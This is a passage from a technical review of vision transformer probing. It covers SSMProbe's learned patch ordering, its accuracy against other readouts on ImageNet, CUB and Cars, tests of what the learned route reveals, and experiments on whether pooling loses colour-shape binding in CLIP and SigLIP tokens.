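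| Accuracy, 20 iterations | 61.7% | 59.8% | 56.8% | 50.2% |

With 20 iterations, accuracy falls as the order becomes softer. At a very high temperature, every place would hold the average token, and the probe would reduce to mean pooling with an extra linear map. One iteration works about as well as 20 at low temperatures and better at high ones. After one iteration, the rows don't add up exactly to one, so some patches get more total weight than others. This freedom may help when the order carries little information.

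### Sinkhorn, SoftSort and NeuralSort

Researchers have developed several other smooth replacements for sorting. SoftSort, which Prillo and Eisenschlos introduced in 2020, compares each score with the sorted scores. If s₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest score, then

Pᵢₖ ∝ exp(−|sᵢ − s₍ₖ₎| / τ),

normalised so that the shares at each place add up to one. NeuralSort, which Grover and colleagues published in 2019, instead uses the distances between all pairs of scores:

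Pᵢₖ ∝ exp([(2k − N − 1) sᵢ − Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ|] / τ),

again normalised at each place. Here, too, place 1 holds the lowest score. Both methods need only one pass, while Sinkhorn needs repeated normalisation.

SoftSort and NeuralSort fill each place with a weighted average of the patch tokens, but they don't guarantee that each patch is used exactly once in total. With scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1, SoftSort uses the middle patch 1.07 times and the outer two 0.97 times each. Sinkhorn, run to convergence, would use each patch exactly once.

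The exact constraint matters more for auditing than for accuracy. Under Sinkhorn, every patch has the same total share, so its influence on the decoder depends only on where the router places it. Under SoftSort or NeuralSort, a patch can also gain influence by having a larger total share across the sequence, so an auditor has to track both effects. The single-iteration results above suggest that the exact constraint adds little accuracy, at least with MAE on CUB.

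SSMProbe can't use some fast sorting methods because it needs a differentiable permutation matrix to move whole tokens, each with 768 numbers, rather than just sort their scores. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) describes one such method, FastSort, whose running time grows only as N log N, but notes that it doesn't produce this matrix. Applying a 196 by 196 matrix to the tokens takes about 30 million multiplications per image, which is more than attention pooling needs but far fewer than a pass through the encoder.

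### Scans and random orders as controls

Unlike a linear probe, SSMProbe has a decoder and a learned patch order. To separate their effects, Wang and Zhang trained the same decoder with fixed orders. The simplest is a raster scan. Three others each read the image along four paths and average the four outputs. One follows snaking rows and columns, one follows diagonals, and one copies the scan of VMamba, a vision model built on state-space layers.

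Two more controls use random orders. One chooses a random order before training and keeps it for every image, while the other draws a new order for each image. The scorer adds only 768 weights, so the learned order has almost no advantage in size. On CUB, the decoder and classifier of the single-path controls have a total of 351,689 parameters, more than twice as many as a linear probe.

In Wang and Zhang's five-seed results with BEiT on Cars, the VMamba-style scan scored 30.9% and the diagonal scan 11.8%. In a later run, whose paths covered the whole grid, the scans scored 65.6% and 68.4% on the first 256 test images. Sampling error on 256 images is about 3 points, far too small to explain the difference, so the earlier paths probably missed part of the image. Both scans remain well below the learned order's 82.2%, but by 14 to 17 points instead of 51 to 70.

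The Hugging Face version of MAE, which Wang and Zhang used, shuffles the patches and returns the tokens in that shuffled order, along with an index for undoing it. On CUB, the raster scan scored 28.6%, the fixed random order 28.5% and the new random orders 28.7%. Such similar scores would be expected if all three probes had received shuffled tokens. In a later test on 256 test images, with the tokens back in their original places, the raster scan scored 14.5% and new random orders 32.8%.

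SSMProbe isn't affected by this problem, because its router produces the same sequence from shuffled tokens. But if the tokens were also shuffled in the ImageNet experiment, its "fixed scans" of MAE were random orders. The gap between those scans and the learned order would then measure the value of sorting by content, not how the learned order compares with reading the image row by row.

### ImageNet results

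Wang and Zhang trained each probe on MAE's frozen tokens for five epochs and repeated the training with five random seeds. The average accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large transformer | 71.6% |
| SSMProbe | 70.3% |
| Attention pooling, one query | 67.7% |
| Best fixed scan | 64.8% |
| Mean pooling | 58.1% |
| CLS token | 56.7% |

With the learned order, the decoder scores 5.5 points higher than its best score without it. SSMProbe also beats a transformer probe closer to its own size, and only the large transformer scores higher. It beats attention pooling by only 2.6 points, and part of that lead may come from the extra parameters in its decoder, since the attention probe has only one query and no value projection.

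The comparison doesn't include a probe with several queries, which would be a harder test. The *Efficient Probing heads* page on Hugging Face lists efficient probing at 75.35% on the same encoder, about 5 points higher than SSMProbe. But efficient probing trained for almost 90 epochs and SSMProbe for only five, so these scores don't show which readout is better.

### CUB and Cars results

For the fine-grained datasets, Wang and Zhang trained each probe for 100 epochs, again with five seeds. The last column below gives the better of the two simple readouts for each encoder.

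| Encoder and dataset | SSMProbe | New random orders | Raster scan | Small transformer | Large transformer | Better of CLS and mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, CUB | 56.7% | 28.7% | 28.6% | 61.0% | 70.1% | 28.9% (CLS) |
| MAE, Cars | 54.9% | 29.1% | 29.0% | 64.1% | 71.1% | 17.6% (mean) |
| BEiT, CUB | 88.1% | 87.5% | 75.9% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.3% (mean) |
| BEiT, Cars | 82.2% | 75.1% | 54.6% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 76.4% (mean) |
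| Supervised ViT, CUB | 85.2% | 83.9% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 85.5% (CLS) |
| Supervised ViT, Cars | 62.4% | 55.2% | 40.5% | 58.4% | 68.7% | 57.0% (CLS) |
| DINOv2, CUB | 82.3% | 68.9% | 35.5% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 89.5% (CLS) |
| DINOv2, Cars | 84.8% | 74.2% | 23.1% | 86.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% (CLS) |

SSMProbe beats the random orders in all eight cases, so sorting by content helps every encoder. The gain ranges from less than a point for BEiT on CUB to 28 points for MAE on CUB.

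SSMProbe is less successful against the simple readouts. It roughly doubles or triples their accuracy on MAE, and on Cars it adds more than 5 points for BEiT and the supervised ViT. On CUB it only matches the best simple readout for those two encoders, which suggests that sorting adds little when a readout already summarizes the image well. DINOv2's CLS token beats SSMProbe by 7.2 points on CUB and 2.7 on Cars. SSMProbe can't use this token because it reads only the patch tokens.

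The small transformer beats SSMProbe on MAE and DINOv2 and loses to it on BEiT and the supervised ViT. The large transformer matches SSMProbe on CUB for BEiT and the supervised ViT and beats it everywhere else, by as much as 16 points for MAE on Cars. Fixed position weights therefore reduce accuracy, most of all on MAE, the encoder for which the learned order helps most. SSMProbe's average for MAE on CUB is also uncertain. Its standard deviation across seeds is 7.5 points, and the temperature experiment above gave 61.7% with the same settings.

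No type of readout is best in every case. DeepSets, which ignores token order, has the highest score for BEiT on CUB, at 88.6%. It passes each token through a small network and then pools the results.

The raster scan does especially badly on DINOv2, scoring 35.5% on CUB, compared with 68.6% for mean pooling of the same tokens. The decoder could nearly reproduce the average by making all its modes very slow, and it reached 68.9% when trained on new random orders. The raster scan's low score therefore comes from what the decoder learned from that order, not from a limit on what the decoder can compute or a lack of information in the tokens.

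### What the router and the decoder each contribute

Wang and Zhang also varied the decoder's state size while keeping the learned order. With MAE on CUB, a state size of one reached 55.2%, a size of four reached 60.4%, and sizes from eight to 256 all scored between 59.2% and 60.8%. At size one, the recurrence is a simple exponential moving average, much like the decoder in the four-token example. It still scores far above mean pooling's 19.6% in the same experiment, so a large memory clearly isn't the source of the gain.

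They concluded that routing, not the sequence model, drives the improvement, but another of their experiments qualifies this. When they replaced the S4 decoder with a one-dimensional convolution, which combines neighbouring places in the sequence, the learned order reached only 31.6% with MAE on CUB and 71.2% with DINOv2. A convolution applies the same weights at every place, so it can't give the end of the sequence more weight than the beginning unless a later step treats the places differently. Sorting seems to help only if the decoder then weights early and late places differently, though even a very small decoder can do that.

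### Replication

*Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* is a preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Wang and Zhang state in their submission checklist that they will release the code after the final conference version, so other researchers currently have to rebuild the probe from its description. Training takes little compute. On a single H100 GPU, training seven probes together took about 20 minutes per seed on MAE's CUB tokens and 2.5 to 3.3 hours on ImageNet.

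A replication should first confirm that the raster scan receives MAE's tokens in their original order, then retrain SSMProbe and a multi-query attention probe on the same schedule. DINOv2 would be a useful second encoder because MAE's shuffling doesn't affect its results, and the learned order on DINOv2 still beats new random orders by more than 10 points on both fine-grained datasets.

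## Testing what a learned patch order reveals

The patch order of a trained SSMProbe depends on the encoder, the labels, and the decoder trained alongside the scorer, so a drawing of that order over a photograph is not purely a map of where the encoder's evidence lies. Wang and Zhang tested the order in several ways, mostly on MAE, and their results help separate these influences. Many of the tests use an image's top 20 patches, which have the highest router scores and sit nearest the end of the sequence.

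### Distance between the top patches

The compactness ratio compares the spread of the top 20 patches with chance:

R₂₀ = (average distance between pairs of top patches) / (the same average for 20 random patches).

A ratio of 1 means that the top patches lie as far apart as random ones. On a 14 by 14 grid, 20 random patches are 7.3 patch widths apart on average. A solid block of 4 by 5 patches would average 2.4, for a ratio of 0.33, which is close to the lowest possible value. SSMProbe's routes fall between these extremes:

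| Encoder and dataset | Compactness ratio | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, ImageNet | 0.58 | 512 |
| MAE, CUB | 0.67 | 128 |
| MAE, Cars | 0.55 | 128 |
| BEiT, CUB | 0.64 | 256 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.53 | 256 |

On CUB, about 12 of MAE's top 20 patches form one connected group. Among 20 random patches, the largest group has about 3.

A router that picked the same 20 patches in the middle of every photograph would also have a low ratio. A second measure, evidence-route spatial information (ERSI), corrects for such habits. It compares two models that predict an image's top patches one at a time. The first uses only m(i), the router's general preference for location i, which Wang and Zhang estimate from a separate set of images. The second also favours patches near those already on the route:

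p₀(i) ∝ m(i)

p_geo(i) ∝ m(i) exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²).

Here dᵢ is the distance from patch i to the nearest earlier patch, and σ sets how quickly the preference fades. Neither model can choose a patch twice. ERSI is the average of log₂(p_geo / p₀) over the patches the router chose, on images not used to fit m or σ. It is measured in bits per patch, and a positive value means nearness to earlier patches helps predict the next one.

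MAE's route scored 0.31 bits on ImageNet, with little variation between five seeds, and 0.49 bits on CUB. At 0.31 bits, the spatial model gives chosen patches a geometric mean of about 1.24 (2^0.31) times the probability that location habits alone would give them. At 0.49 bits, the factor is 1.40. On ImageNet, the best σ was 2 patch widths for all five seeds. At that σ, a patch next to an earlier one keeps 88% of its original weight in the model, and one six widths away keeps 1%.

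Both measures show that the top patches cluster, but clustering doesn't necessarily come from training the scorer. For any scorer u,

|u·hᵢ − u·hⱼ| ≤ ‖u‖ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖.

If neighbouring tokens are similar, even a scorer with random weights gives them similar scores, so its top patches tend to form groups. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) defines a measure of how the similarity between patch tokens varies with their grid distance, and uses it to compare 27 encoders. An encoder may have a low compactness ratio only because its tokens change slowly across the image. The baselines here, random patches and location habits, don't control for this. A better baseline would be the route of an untrained scorer on the same tokens.

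### How often the route lands on the bird

Wang and Zhang tested whether the route follows a photograph's content by comparing it with the official bird outlines in all 5,794 CUB test images. They counted a patch as part of the bird if the bird covered more than half of it.

On average, 55.4% of MAE's top 20 patches were on the bird, compared with 12.6% of randomly chosen patches. A baseline that kept the router's preference for certain locations but ignored the image reached 33.3%. The bird is presumably near the centre of many photographs, so a router can do fairly well by favouring the centre. Location accounts for about 21 of the 43 percentage points separating the route from random choice, and the image accounts for the other 22.

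The last 22 points are the best evidence in these tests that the route depends on what the photograph shows. The scorer is linear and was trained only on species labels, so MAE's frozen tokens must contain a direction along which bird patches score higher than much of the background.

About 9 of the top 20 patches still lie on the background or along the bird's edge. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a small bird may cover fewer than 20 patches. Others may be tokens outside the bird that still hold information about it. The outlines can't distinguish these cases from patches the router chose for the background itself.

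### Agreement with the encoder's attention

Wang and Zhang also compared the route with two maps of the encoder's attention on 256 CUB images. The first is the last layer's attention from the CLS token to each patch, averaged over heads. The second, attention rollout, estimates how information flows to the CLS token through all the layers. It represents each layer by the matrix ½A + ½I, where A contains the layer's attention weights and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token that passes through unchanged. Multiplying these matrices together gives a weight for each patch.

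The table shows the rank correlation between the route scores and each map. It also gives the overlap of their top 20 patches, calculated as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Encoder | Correlation, rollout | Overlap, rollout | Correlation, last layer | Overlap, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| BEiT | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
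| Supervised ViT | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| DINOv2 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Two random sets of 20 patches would have an overlap of about 0.05, so MAE's route shares more top patches with rollout than expected by chance, even though the full rankings are almost unrelated. In the supervised ViT's last layer, the correlation over all patches is moderate, but the two top-20 sets hardly overlap. A correlation over all patches can therefore miss how much the top patches overlap.

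Weak agreement with rollout is poor evidence against the route, because rollout is often bad at identifying the patches a model depends on. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tested four explanation methods by masking patches in order of importance. If a method ranks patches well, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important patches are masked first and slowly when they are masked last. The score is the difference between the areas under the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and the other three methods scored between 0.34 and 0.38. On a two-class test with VOC images, rollout scored 0.15 and the others at least 0.40.

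MAE's rollout maps are also nearly flat. Their weights vary by only about a fifth of the average weight, so small differences determine much of the ranking. And both maps describe attention from the CLS token, which SSMProbe doesn't use and MAE's loss never trained to summarize the image.

### Rearranging the trained sequence

The next tests change the order after the router has produced it and leave the trained decoder and classifier as they are. Wang and Zhang ran them on 512 ImageNet images with the five MAE probes from their main comparison:

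| Order given to the decoder | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Learned order | 73.9% | |
| Neighbouring places swapped | 73.7% | −0.2 |
| Four blocks rearranged | 25.7% | −48.2 |
| Sequence shifted by half its length | 23.3% | −50.6 |
| Full shuffle | 18.2% | −55.7 |
| Reversed order | 7.6% | −66.3 |

The decoder clearly depends on the large-scale order of the sequence. Reversal does more damage than shuffling, and the position weights explain why. Averaged over all possible shuffles, every place receives the average token, so the decoder's output becomes

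(Σₖ Gₖ) r_mean,

where Gₖ is the weight of place k. This is the mean-pooled vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, and some of the information in it remains usable. A reversal instead consistently gives the patches meant for the end of the sequence the weights meant for the beginning.

Shuffling the learned order after training lowers accuracy by 56 points, partly because the decoder and classifier trained only on that order. When Wang and Zhang trained the same kind of decoder on new random orders from the start, it reached 63.9% on ImageNet, 6.4 points below SSMProbe's 70.3%. This 6.4-point gap is the better estimate of what ordering by content adds, and most of the 56-point loss must come from changing the order after training.

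Swapping neighbours may have a tiny effect because neighbouring places hold nearly the same blend of patches. In a separate set of MAE probes on CUB, the router spread about 95% of patches over at least 22 places each. If the ImageNet probes spread patches as widely, swapping two neighbouring places would change little. The tiny effect therefore doesn't show that fine order would be unimportant in a probe that put exactly one patch in each place.

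Wang and Zhang report several other figures for shuffling from different experiments. The same five ImageNet probes lost 52.1 points on a larger set of 2,048 images, and a single MAE probe on CUB lost 43.8 points on 1,024 images. Another group of five ImageNet probes, trained separately for a study of ordering, lost only 36.5 points, from 71.2% to 34.7%. The two ImageNet groups were about equally accurate before the shuffle, so a probe's dependence on its trained order can vary a good deal without visibly affecting its normal accuracy.

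Random orders can also be used to check how good the learned order is for an individual image. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) puts the number of possible orders for 196 patches at more than 10³⁶⁵, so they cannot all be tested. Wang and Zhang sampled 7.2 million for each of five ImageNet images and recorded the score of the correct class before the softmax. The learned order scored higher than 97.4% of the samples. On nine patches from the centre of each image, where they could test all 362,880 orders, it scored higher than only 69.3%.

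Some random orders thus give the correct class a higher score than the learned order does. This is expected because the router sets the order without using class scores. The comparison also has two limitations besides the small number of images. A higher score for the correct class helps only if the other classes' scores rise less, and the learned route blends patches while each random order keeps them separate.

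### Removing the top patches

Removing an image's top 20 patches lowered the five ImageNet probes' scores by 19.9 points on the 512 images. Removing 20 random patches lowered them by 0.9 points, and removing the 20 patches most similar to the CLS token lowered them by 3.1. On 2,048 images the three losses were smaller, at 16.3, 0.4 and 2.0 points, but the first was still by far the largest. Removing the top 20 patches lowered the single CUB probe's score by 41.9 points.

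The result confirms that the router gives its highest scores to patches that the trained probe depends on, which the design nearly guarantees. These patches sit at the end of the sequence, where even the fast-fading parts of the decoder's memory can still use them. On 128 CUB images, the 20 patches with the highest router scores had a 97% overlap with the 20 that contributed most to the output. Removing the 20 top-scored patches therefore removes nearly all of the largest contributions, while removing 20 random patches removes only about two of the top 20.

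Suppose a bird's head and wing identify its species equally well, and training happens to place heads at the end of the sequence. The decoder and classifier adjust to finding heads there. If a researcher removes the heads, accuracy falls whether other patches take those positions or the positions stay empty. The drop shows what this probe relies on. Training a new probe on only the remaining patches would test whether the information exists elsewhere, and that probe might do just as well as the first.

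MAE's tokens seem to carry a lot of repeated evidence, and the probe draws on a small part of it. In a related test on 2,048 ImageNet images, Wang and Zhang removed 100 random patches, more than half of each image, and one of the probes lost only 2.1 points. When they removed the 100 patches most similar to the CLS token instead, it lost 13.5 points, still less than the average loss from removing the router's top 20.

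Another weakness of removal tests on whole images is that the removed region has to be filled with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine ways of filling removed regions for a vision transformer, over 6,000 explanations, and found that deletion test scores depended too heavily on the fill to be reliable. Removing tokens after the encoder avoids this choice, but it shortens the sequence and so moves the remaining patches to positions with different weights.

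The route also correlates only weakly with two simpler rankings. On the 512 images, its rank correlation was −0.04 with similarity to the CLS token and −0.20 with token norm.

### Other seeds, altered images and new datasets

The learned order is informative about the encoder or the task only if it doesn't depend mostly on the random start of training. On ImageNet, the five MAE probes ranked patches almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.994 between seeds, and each pair agreed on about 94% of the top 20 patches. When Wang and Zhang fed the sequence from one probe's router into another probe's decoder, accuracy was 71.21%, compared with 71.18% when each decoder used its own router. With the encoder, labels and type of decoder fixed, ImageNet's 1.3 million images evidently determine the scorer's 768 weights quite closely.

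They checked the route's stability on altered photographs with one MAE probe and 128 CUB images. Adding faint noise to the pixels was an easy test: the new and old rankings had a correlation of 0.995, and accuracy fell from 59.4% to 57.8%, a difference of two images. Cropping each photograph to 90% of its height and width, then enlarging it again, lowered the correlation to 0.78 and the overlap of the top 20 to 69%, when they matched the locations visible in both versions. The crop changes the content and grid position of nearly every patch, so the encoder produces new tokens throughout. A route map therefore describes one framing of a photograph, and details that disappear after a slight crop deserve little weight.

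Moving the scorer to another dataset changes the task while keeping the encoder. Wang and Zhang took the scorer from an MAE probe on CUB, froze it, and trained a new decoder and classifier on Cars. They then did the reverse. For comparison, they trained one probe with a frozen random scorer and another with every part trainable:

| Dataset for the new decoder | Random scorer | Transferred scorer | Scorer trained on this dataset |
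|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 29.7% | 41.2% | 53.4% |
| CUB | 20.8% | 40.2% | 61.2% |

The transferred scorer clearly beats the random one, but its accuracy is 12 points lower on Cars and 21 lower on CUB than that of a scorer trained on the dataset itself. In both directions, it recovers about 48% of the gain from that training. Scoring the main object above its background would help with both birds and cars and could account for the half that transfers, while choosing between a beak and a wing would help only with birds. These explanations are guesses, since accuracy alone doesn't show which patches the transferred scorer scores highest. The even split is also uncertain, because accuracies for MAE on CUB vary by several points between training runs.

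A stricter version of the test paired ImageNet-trained routers with a decoder from CUB, without retraining. Accuracy fell from 55.9% to 41.2%, while a shuffle lowered it to about 12%. ImageNet's many bird classes may again have helped.

### Replacing the decoder

The most informative test for interpreting maps of the route keeps the encoder and the labels but changes the decoder. Wang and Zhang replaced S4 with a list of directly learned numbers, one for each place in the sequence:

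r = Σₖ αₖ tₖ.

Here tₖ is the blend of patches at place k, and αₖ is the same for every image. The researchers trained new probes with this decoder on CUB and again measured how compact the top 20 patches were on the same 256 images. In the table below, a seed counts as compact if its ratio is below 1.

| Encoder | Ratio with S4 | Ratio with learned weights | Compact seeds with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
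| BEiT | 0.64 | 0.81 | 3 of 5 |
| DINOv2 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 5 of 5 |

All ten S4 probes were compact. With the new decoder, BEiT's results differed sharply between seeds, which the averages don't show. Three seeds hardly changed, with ratios of 0.69, 0.61 and 0.59, while the other two rose from 0.63 and 0.73 to 1.07 each, which is slightly more scattered than random patches. DINOv2's ratio rose for every seed.

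Changing the decoder altered compactness more than changing the encoder did. With S4, DINOv2's route was more compact than BEiT's, with a ratio 0.11 lower. Switching decoders raised the ratio by 0.17 for BEiT and 0.30 for DINOv2, leaving the two nearly tied. The difference between these two encoders therefore depends on which decoder they share, which qualifies Wang and Zhang's argument that a shared decoder exposes differences between encoders in the geometry of their routes.

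Such changes have little visible effect on accuracy. DINOv2 reached 80.6% with the learned weights and 81.9% with S4. For MAE, two of the five runs with learned weights failed, at 22% and 32%, and the other three reached 59%, 59% and 60%. If the compactness ratios are in the same seed order as the accuracies, the successful runs had ratios of 0.93, 0.53 and 0.95. One probe would then have relied on a fairly tight cluster of patches and the other two on patches spread almost at random, even though all three used the same encoder, labels and decoder and scored nearly the same. BEiT's compact and scattered runs didn't differ consistently in accuracy either.

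### Why two fixed decoders produce different routes

The formulas narrow down the possible causes. S4 handles each of a token's 768 features separately. For feature j, the weight of place k (leaving out the skip connection, which affects only the last place) is

gₖⱼ = Re Σ_q Cⱼ_q μ_qᴺ⁻ᵏ B_q,

where the sum runs over the decoder's 128 modes and μ_q is the decay factor of mode q. Wang and Zhang state that all the features share S4's parameters. If this includes the output coefficients C, then gₖⱼ is the same number for every j, and the decoder computes

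r = Σₖ gₖ tₖ.

This has the same form as the replacement decoder. Both would multiply whole tokens by fixed numbers, so their routes could differ only because of how each decoder produces those numbers and how training adjusts them. This is an inference from Wang and Zhang's formulas, not an experimental finding they present, and it depends on the features sharing C.

The parameter count suggests that they don't. The S4 probes for CUB that read a fixed order have 351,689 parameters, of which the classifier uses 153,800, leaving 197,889. Giving each of the 768 features its own 128 complex output coefficients takes 196,608, since a complex number counts as two parameters. A separate skip connection for each feature would take another 768. The remaining 513 are exactly enough for one shared set of modes, one shared set of input coefficients and a single step size.

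*Long Sequence Decoder Network for Mobile Sensing* (2024) explains that in diagonal versions of S4, the weights for each output channel depend on the product of B and that channel's own C. Separate output coefficients would therefore give SSMProbe 768 different weight curves, one per feature. It could put most of the weight at the end of the sequence for one feature and spread it almost evenly for another, while the replacement decoder must use a single curve for all features. Some of the change in compactness may therefore come from S4's extra flexibility. On DINOv2, that flexibility adds only about one point of accuracy, which is within the spread between seeds.

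Differences in training probably matter under either reading. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (2022) describes the weights of such a decoder as its coefficients multiplied by a table of powers of the modes. With 128 complex modes, the decoder can in principle match almost any list of 196 weights. But changing one mode changes the weights of many places together, while weights learned directly can change independently.

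S4's decaying modes also make early and late places unequal before training begins, so the scorer can learn from the loss immediately. If the directly learned weights all start at the same value, order has no effect on the output at first, and the scorer gets no useful gradient until the weights differ. Small random differences early in training could then decide which order develops, which might explain the variation between seeds.

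Even S4's starting curve depends on the choice of step size. According to *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025), the discrete modes depend strongly on this setting. In one common initialisation, every mode has a continuous rate with a real part of −1/2. If such a mode doesn't oscillate, it halves a token's weight about every 28 places at a step size of 0.05, Wang and Zhang's initial value, and about every 14 places at 0.1. A map of the top patches could also change with the step size, but nobody seems to have tested this.

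### Encoder, task and decoder

An earlier version of the work, *Rethink MAE with Linear Time-Invariant Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), treats the learned order mainly as a discovery about the encoder. Wang chose S4 over more selective sequence models so that any gain would have to come from the order, which would keep the analysis on the properties of MAE's tokens. The current version is more cautious and says that the frozen features, the task's labels and the decoder's weights jointly influence the order, a view the decoder swap supports.

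The tests best support the claim that MAE's tokens allow a linear scorer to favour the bird beyond what location alone would explain. Changing the decoder can alter the route, but it can't add that information to the frozen tokens. The losses from moving the scorer between CUB and Cars show that the labels determine which of the many directions in the tokens it uses. How tightly the top patches cluster depends heavily on the decoder. So does the meaning of a high rank, since the same place can have a large weight in one trained decoder and a small one in another.

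Comparing encoders by the shape of their routes therefore requires more than one decoder and several seeds for each. Changing the decoder alone can shift compactness by more than 0.1, which is the difference between BEiT and DINOv2 with S4.

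## Does low probe accuracy mean the information is missing?

Readouts that treat patches unequally score far higher than mean pooling on MAE's tokens, so a low score can come from the readout as well as the encoder. To tell these causes apart, Michalkiewicz and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and vary only the readout, including one that uses the known location of the object in question.

### Changing only the readout

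The test compares four readouts. Two of them describe the whole image: mean pooling and the encoder's own summary vector. The third is attention pooling with a single query, which Michalkiewicz and colleagues call a foveated readout. The fourth is an oracle, which averages only the M patch tokens that overlap the target object:

r_oracle = (1/M) Σ hᵢ, summed over the target's tokens.

The oracle needs someone to mark the target in every test image, so it is useful only for diagnosis. The attention query learns from the class labels alone, with no information about location. The pattern of scores then points to a cause:

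| Mean or summary vector | Attention pooling | Oracle | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The tokens contain the information, and global pooling loses it |
| Low | Low | High | The tokens contain it, but the query hasn't learned where to look |
| Low | Low | Low | The target's tokens may lack it |
| High | High or low | Low | The information lies outside the target's tokens |

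A high oracle score is stronger evidence that information is present than a low score is that it is missing. A classifier can fail to use information that the tokens contain, because it has too few training images or is too simple. Self-attention may also have moved the information to tokens elsewhere in the image. Before concluding that the information is absent, a researcher should try a larger classifier and attention over all the tokens. Training a classifier on the target's raw pixels also helps. If that classifier succeeds where every token probe fails, the encoder has probably discarded the information or stored it in a form that is hard to use.

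### How an average loses the pairing of colour and shape

Suppose each object fills one patch, and its token is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Image A shows a red circle and a blue triangle, while image B shows a red triangle and a blue circle. Their average tokens are

A: ½[(red + circle) + (blue + triangle)]
B: ½[(red + triangle) + (blue + circle)].

Both averages are computed from the same four vectors, so they are equal, and no classifier of any size can distinguish the images using only the average. Researchers use the term "binding" for the pairing of properties that belong to one object.

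Unequal weights avoid this loss. If a query gives weight a to the red object and 1 − a to the blue one, the two pooled vectors differ by

(2a − 1)(circle − triangle).

Mean pooling sets a to ½, which makes the difference zero. If the red token scores 2 points higher than the blue one, a is 0.88 and pooling keeps 76% of the difference between a circle and a triangle.

The example assumes that colour and shape simply add. If the encoder also computes a feature that is active only for red circles, that feature survives averaging. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP's image vector contains some binding information. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects and trained a linear classifier to name the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube. It was right 96% of the time on held-out images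 with eight possible colours. A classifier that knew both colours but not which object had which would be right about half the time. Accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

A second experiment by Koishigarina and colleagues is weaker evidence of binding. They trained classifiers to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while a randomly initialised CLIP stayed at chance. But a classifier could solve this task using a vector that recorded only the total of each colour and shape, because a scene has one more sphere than green objects if the red sphere is present, and equal numbers otherwise. The two-object experiment doesn't have this problem, because swapping the colours leaves the totals unchanged.

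### One target among 10 to 50 distractors

Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested binding in much more crowded scenes. Their main encoder was a version of SigLIP that turns a 384 by 384 pixel image into 729 patch tokens. Each image has a white background with one target and 10 to 50 distractors. The target is red, yellow or purple and either a circle or an upright triangle, so there are six classes. Some distractors share the target's colour and others share its shape, but only the target combines one of the three target colours with one of the two target shapes. The target is about two patches wide and covers at most about half a percent of the image.

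The main measure uses pairs of images. In the edited copy, the target exchanges its colour, its shape or both with other objects. This changes the correct answer but not the number of objects of each colour or each shape. The probe gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly, which independent guessing would achieve 1/36, or 2.8%, of the time. These are the results over 9,366 pairs:

| Encoder | Summary vector | Mean pooling | Attention, one query | Oracle |
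|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 3.2% | 3.5% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| CLIP | 8.7% | 2.6% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

All three encoders fit the first row of the decision table. The classifiers here have a hidden layer of 128 units, but linear classifiers showed the same pattern, with accuracy of at most 2.8% for mean pooling and at least 94.1% for attention. Extra capacity after pooling therefore helped little.

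One query is enough for this task because the scenes are built so that adding separate scores for colour and shape picks out the targets. Suppose target colours and target shapes each add 5 points to a token's score. Target tokens then score 10 and tokens from distractors that share only one of these features score 5, so each target token gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight as each of those distractor tokens. Adding scores would fail if the targets were red circles and blue triangles and the distractors were red triangles and blue circles, because the two targets' scores would have the same total as the two distractors' scores. High accuracy in the clutter experiment doesn't show that one query could solve that harder problem.

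### Counting instead of binding

The mean-pooled probe does much better than chance on single images, even though its 3.5% looks like guessing. With SigLIP, it correctly classified 65.7% of images with 10 to 19 distractors and 44.8% of those with 40 or more, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Counting explains most of this difference. If the target is a circle, the image has two to four circles and one to three upright triangles. A probe using only these two totals could classify the target's shape correctly in up to 7/9 (78%) of images. The target's colour is also slightly more common than it would otherwise be, though this is harder to detect among many distractors. On the paired test, a probe using only totals would give the same answer for both images and so score zero.

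The errors fit this account. The mean-pooled probe's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 66.6% when the number of distractors with the target's shape increased from one to three, but fell from 67.0% to 42.1% when the number with the other target shape increased from one to three. The attention probe's accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.6% in both cases.

Counting was also a useful shortcut during training, because Michalkiewicz and colleagues used the edited images only for testing. The paired test shows that the mean-pooled probe didn't learn binding, but the average could still contain a weak binding signal. Training on images in which the totals don't predict the target would be a better test for such a signal. The probe probably would have learned a strong, easily used signal, though, since this would have reduced the training loss well below what counting allows.

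A colour-free version of the task helps separate binding from dilution, in which averaging weakens small details. Every object is black, the target is half its earlier size, and the label is whether the image contains a circle or an upright triangle. The edit replaces one shape with the other, so the totals change and the task doesn't require binding. A probe that guessed would get both images right 25% of the time.

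| Encoder | Summary vector | Mean pooling | Attention, one query | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 53.6% | 58.9% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| CLIP | 53.8% | 35.8% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 64.3% | 70.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% |

Mean pooling keeps part of the signal here, as expected if averaging dilutes it. In the coloured task, where the edit also leaves the totals unchanged, mean pooling keeps almost nothing the probe can use.

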